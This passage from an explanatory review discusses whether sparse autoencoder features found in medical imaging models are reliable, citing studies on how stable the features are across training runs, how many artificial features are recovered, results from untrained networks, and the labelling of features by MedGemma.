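| Wesp and colleagues | DINOv3 | transformer | organs and the direction of the slice |
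| Wesp and colleagues | BiomedParse | not stated | organs and the direction of the slice |

None of these studies tested for or reported a feature that responds to a lesion's location regardless of its outline, or to its outline regardless of its location. Wesp and colleagues couldn't have found a feature for a lesion's outline, because their scans covered normal anatomy.

A feature that is active over masses doesn't necessarily encode their location. The mammography autoencoders apply the same calculation at every position, so one "mass" feature could mark masses anywhere in the breast. Researchers could test sparse features with planted lesions, just as they could test single units.

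### Would a second autoencoder find the same features?

The features an autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model and text, changing only these weights. For a large model, Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in one autoencoder had a close counterpart in the other. For a much smaller model the figure was 42%, and about 35% of the features in one autoencoder were missing from all eight others trained on that model. Some of these unmatched features had clear descriptions, so a feature that is easy to interpret may still not appear when an autoencoder is trained again from different starting weights.

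*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the weight on sparsity smoothly traded sparsity against accuracy. No setting stood out as the correct one, which is some evidence that a layer has no single correct set of features.

Paulo and Belrose still call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a layer's activations. They also found that autoencoders trained with the penalty described above, which Renzulli and colleagues and Nakka used, were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of features. A feature that tracked spiculation in new patients would be informative even if a second autoencoder divided up the layer differently. But Renzulli and colleagues, Nakka, and Wesp and colleagues don't report training a second autoencoder to check for such differences.

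An autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately without recovering the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known patterns, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the patterns, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered patterns were common ones. An autoencoder trained on a medical classifier's activations could therefore account for most of the variation and still miss a rare outline that matters for diagnosis.

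### Readable features from untrained networks

An autoencoder can produce readable features even from an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained language models with copies that had random weights. A language model could often describe the autoencoder features from both about equally well. One possible reason is that a random network preserves patterns already present in its input. A random network given CT slices might likewise yield a readable "lung" feature simply because lungs are dark.

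Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how abstract the features were, which readability scores don't detect. In the trained models, features in later layers depended less on single words, whereas those in the random models stayed tied to one word or a few.

Wesp and colleagues partly answer this objection for medical images, because they also trained autoencoders on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. The autoencoders' R² reached 0.915 on this copy, close to that on the trained model. But the random copy's features identified anatomy with an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65, compared with about 0.82 for the trained model's best setting, so training had clearly added useful information. On the measure of how consistently a feature's top images showed the same organs, the trained BiomedParse scored 0.04 to 0.39, which overlapped with the random copy's 0.04 to 0.20, while DINOv3 scored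 0.36 to 0.71. The researchers didn't ask MedGemma to judge the random copy's features, so it is unclear how far the scores of 70 and 83 exceed those of an untrained network.

### A language model's verdict and a clinician's

MedGemma both wrote and judged the descriptions in two of these studies. If it tends to confuse scarring with fluid, it could give a feature the wrong name and then confirm that name. Renzulli et al. and Wesp et al. both accept that experts still need to check the results. The method is still useful because no radiologist has time to examine 8,192 features, and a model can reduce them to a manageable number. Several radiologists could check the 21 descriptions that passed in *MedSAE* by hand.

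*Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknowns. A wrong name for a feature does less harm in that setting if researchers treat it as a suggestion to investigate. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders this way with abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. They looked for features that predicted later disease in one group of patients, then applied the same autoencoders, unchanged, to others. Of 4,463 significant associations, 69.3% held in a separate internal group and 74.3% at another site.

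These features can't be accidents of a single hospital's data, but their names could still be wrong. A feature labelled "splenomegaly" (an enlarged spleen) could predict liver disease by responding to something else that often accompanies an enlarged spleen. Comparing the feature's strength with spleen measurements, among patients whose livers look alike, would test the name directly.
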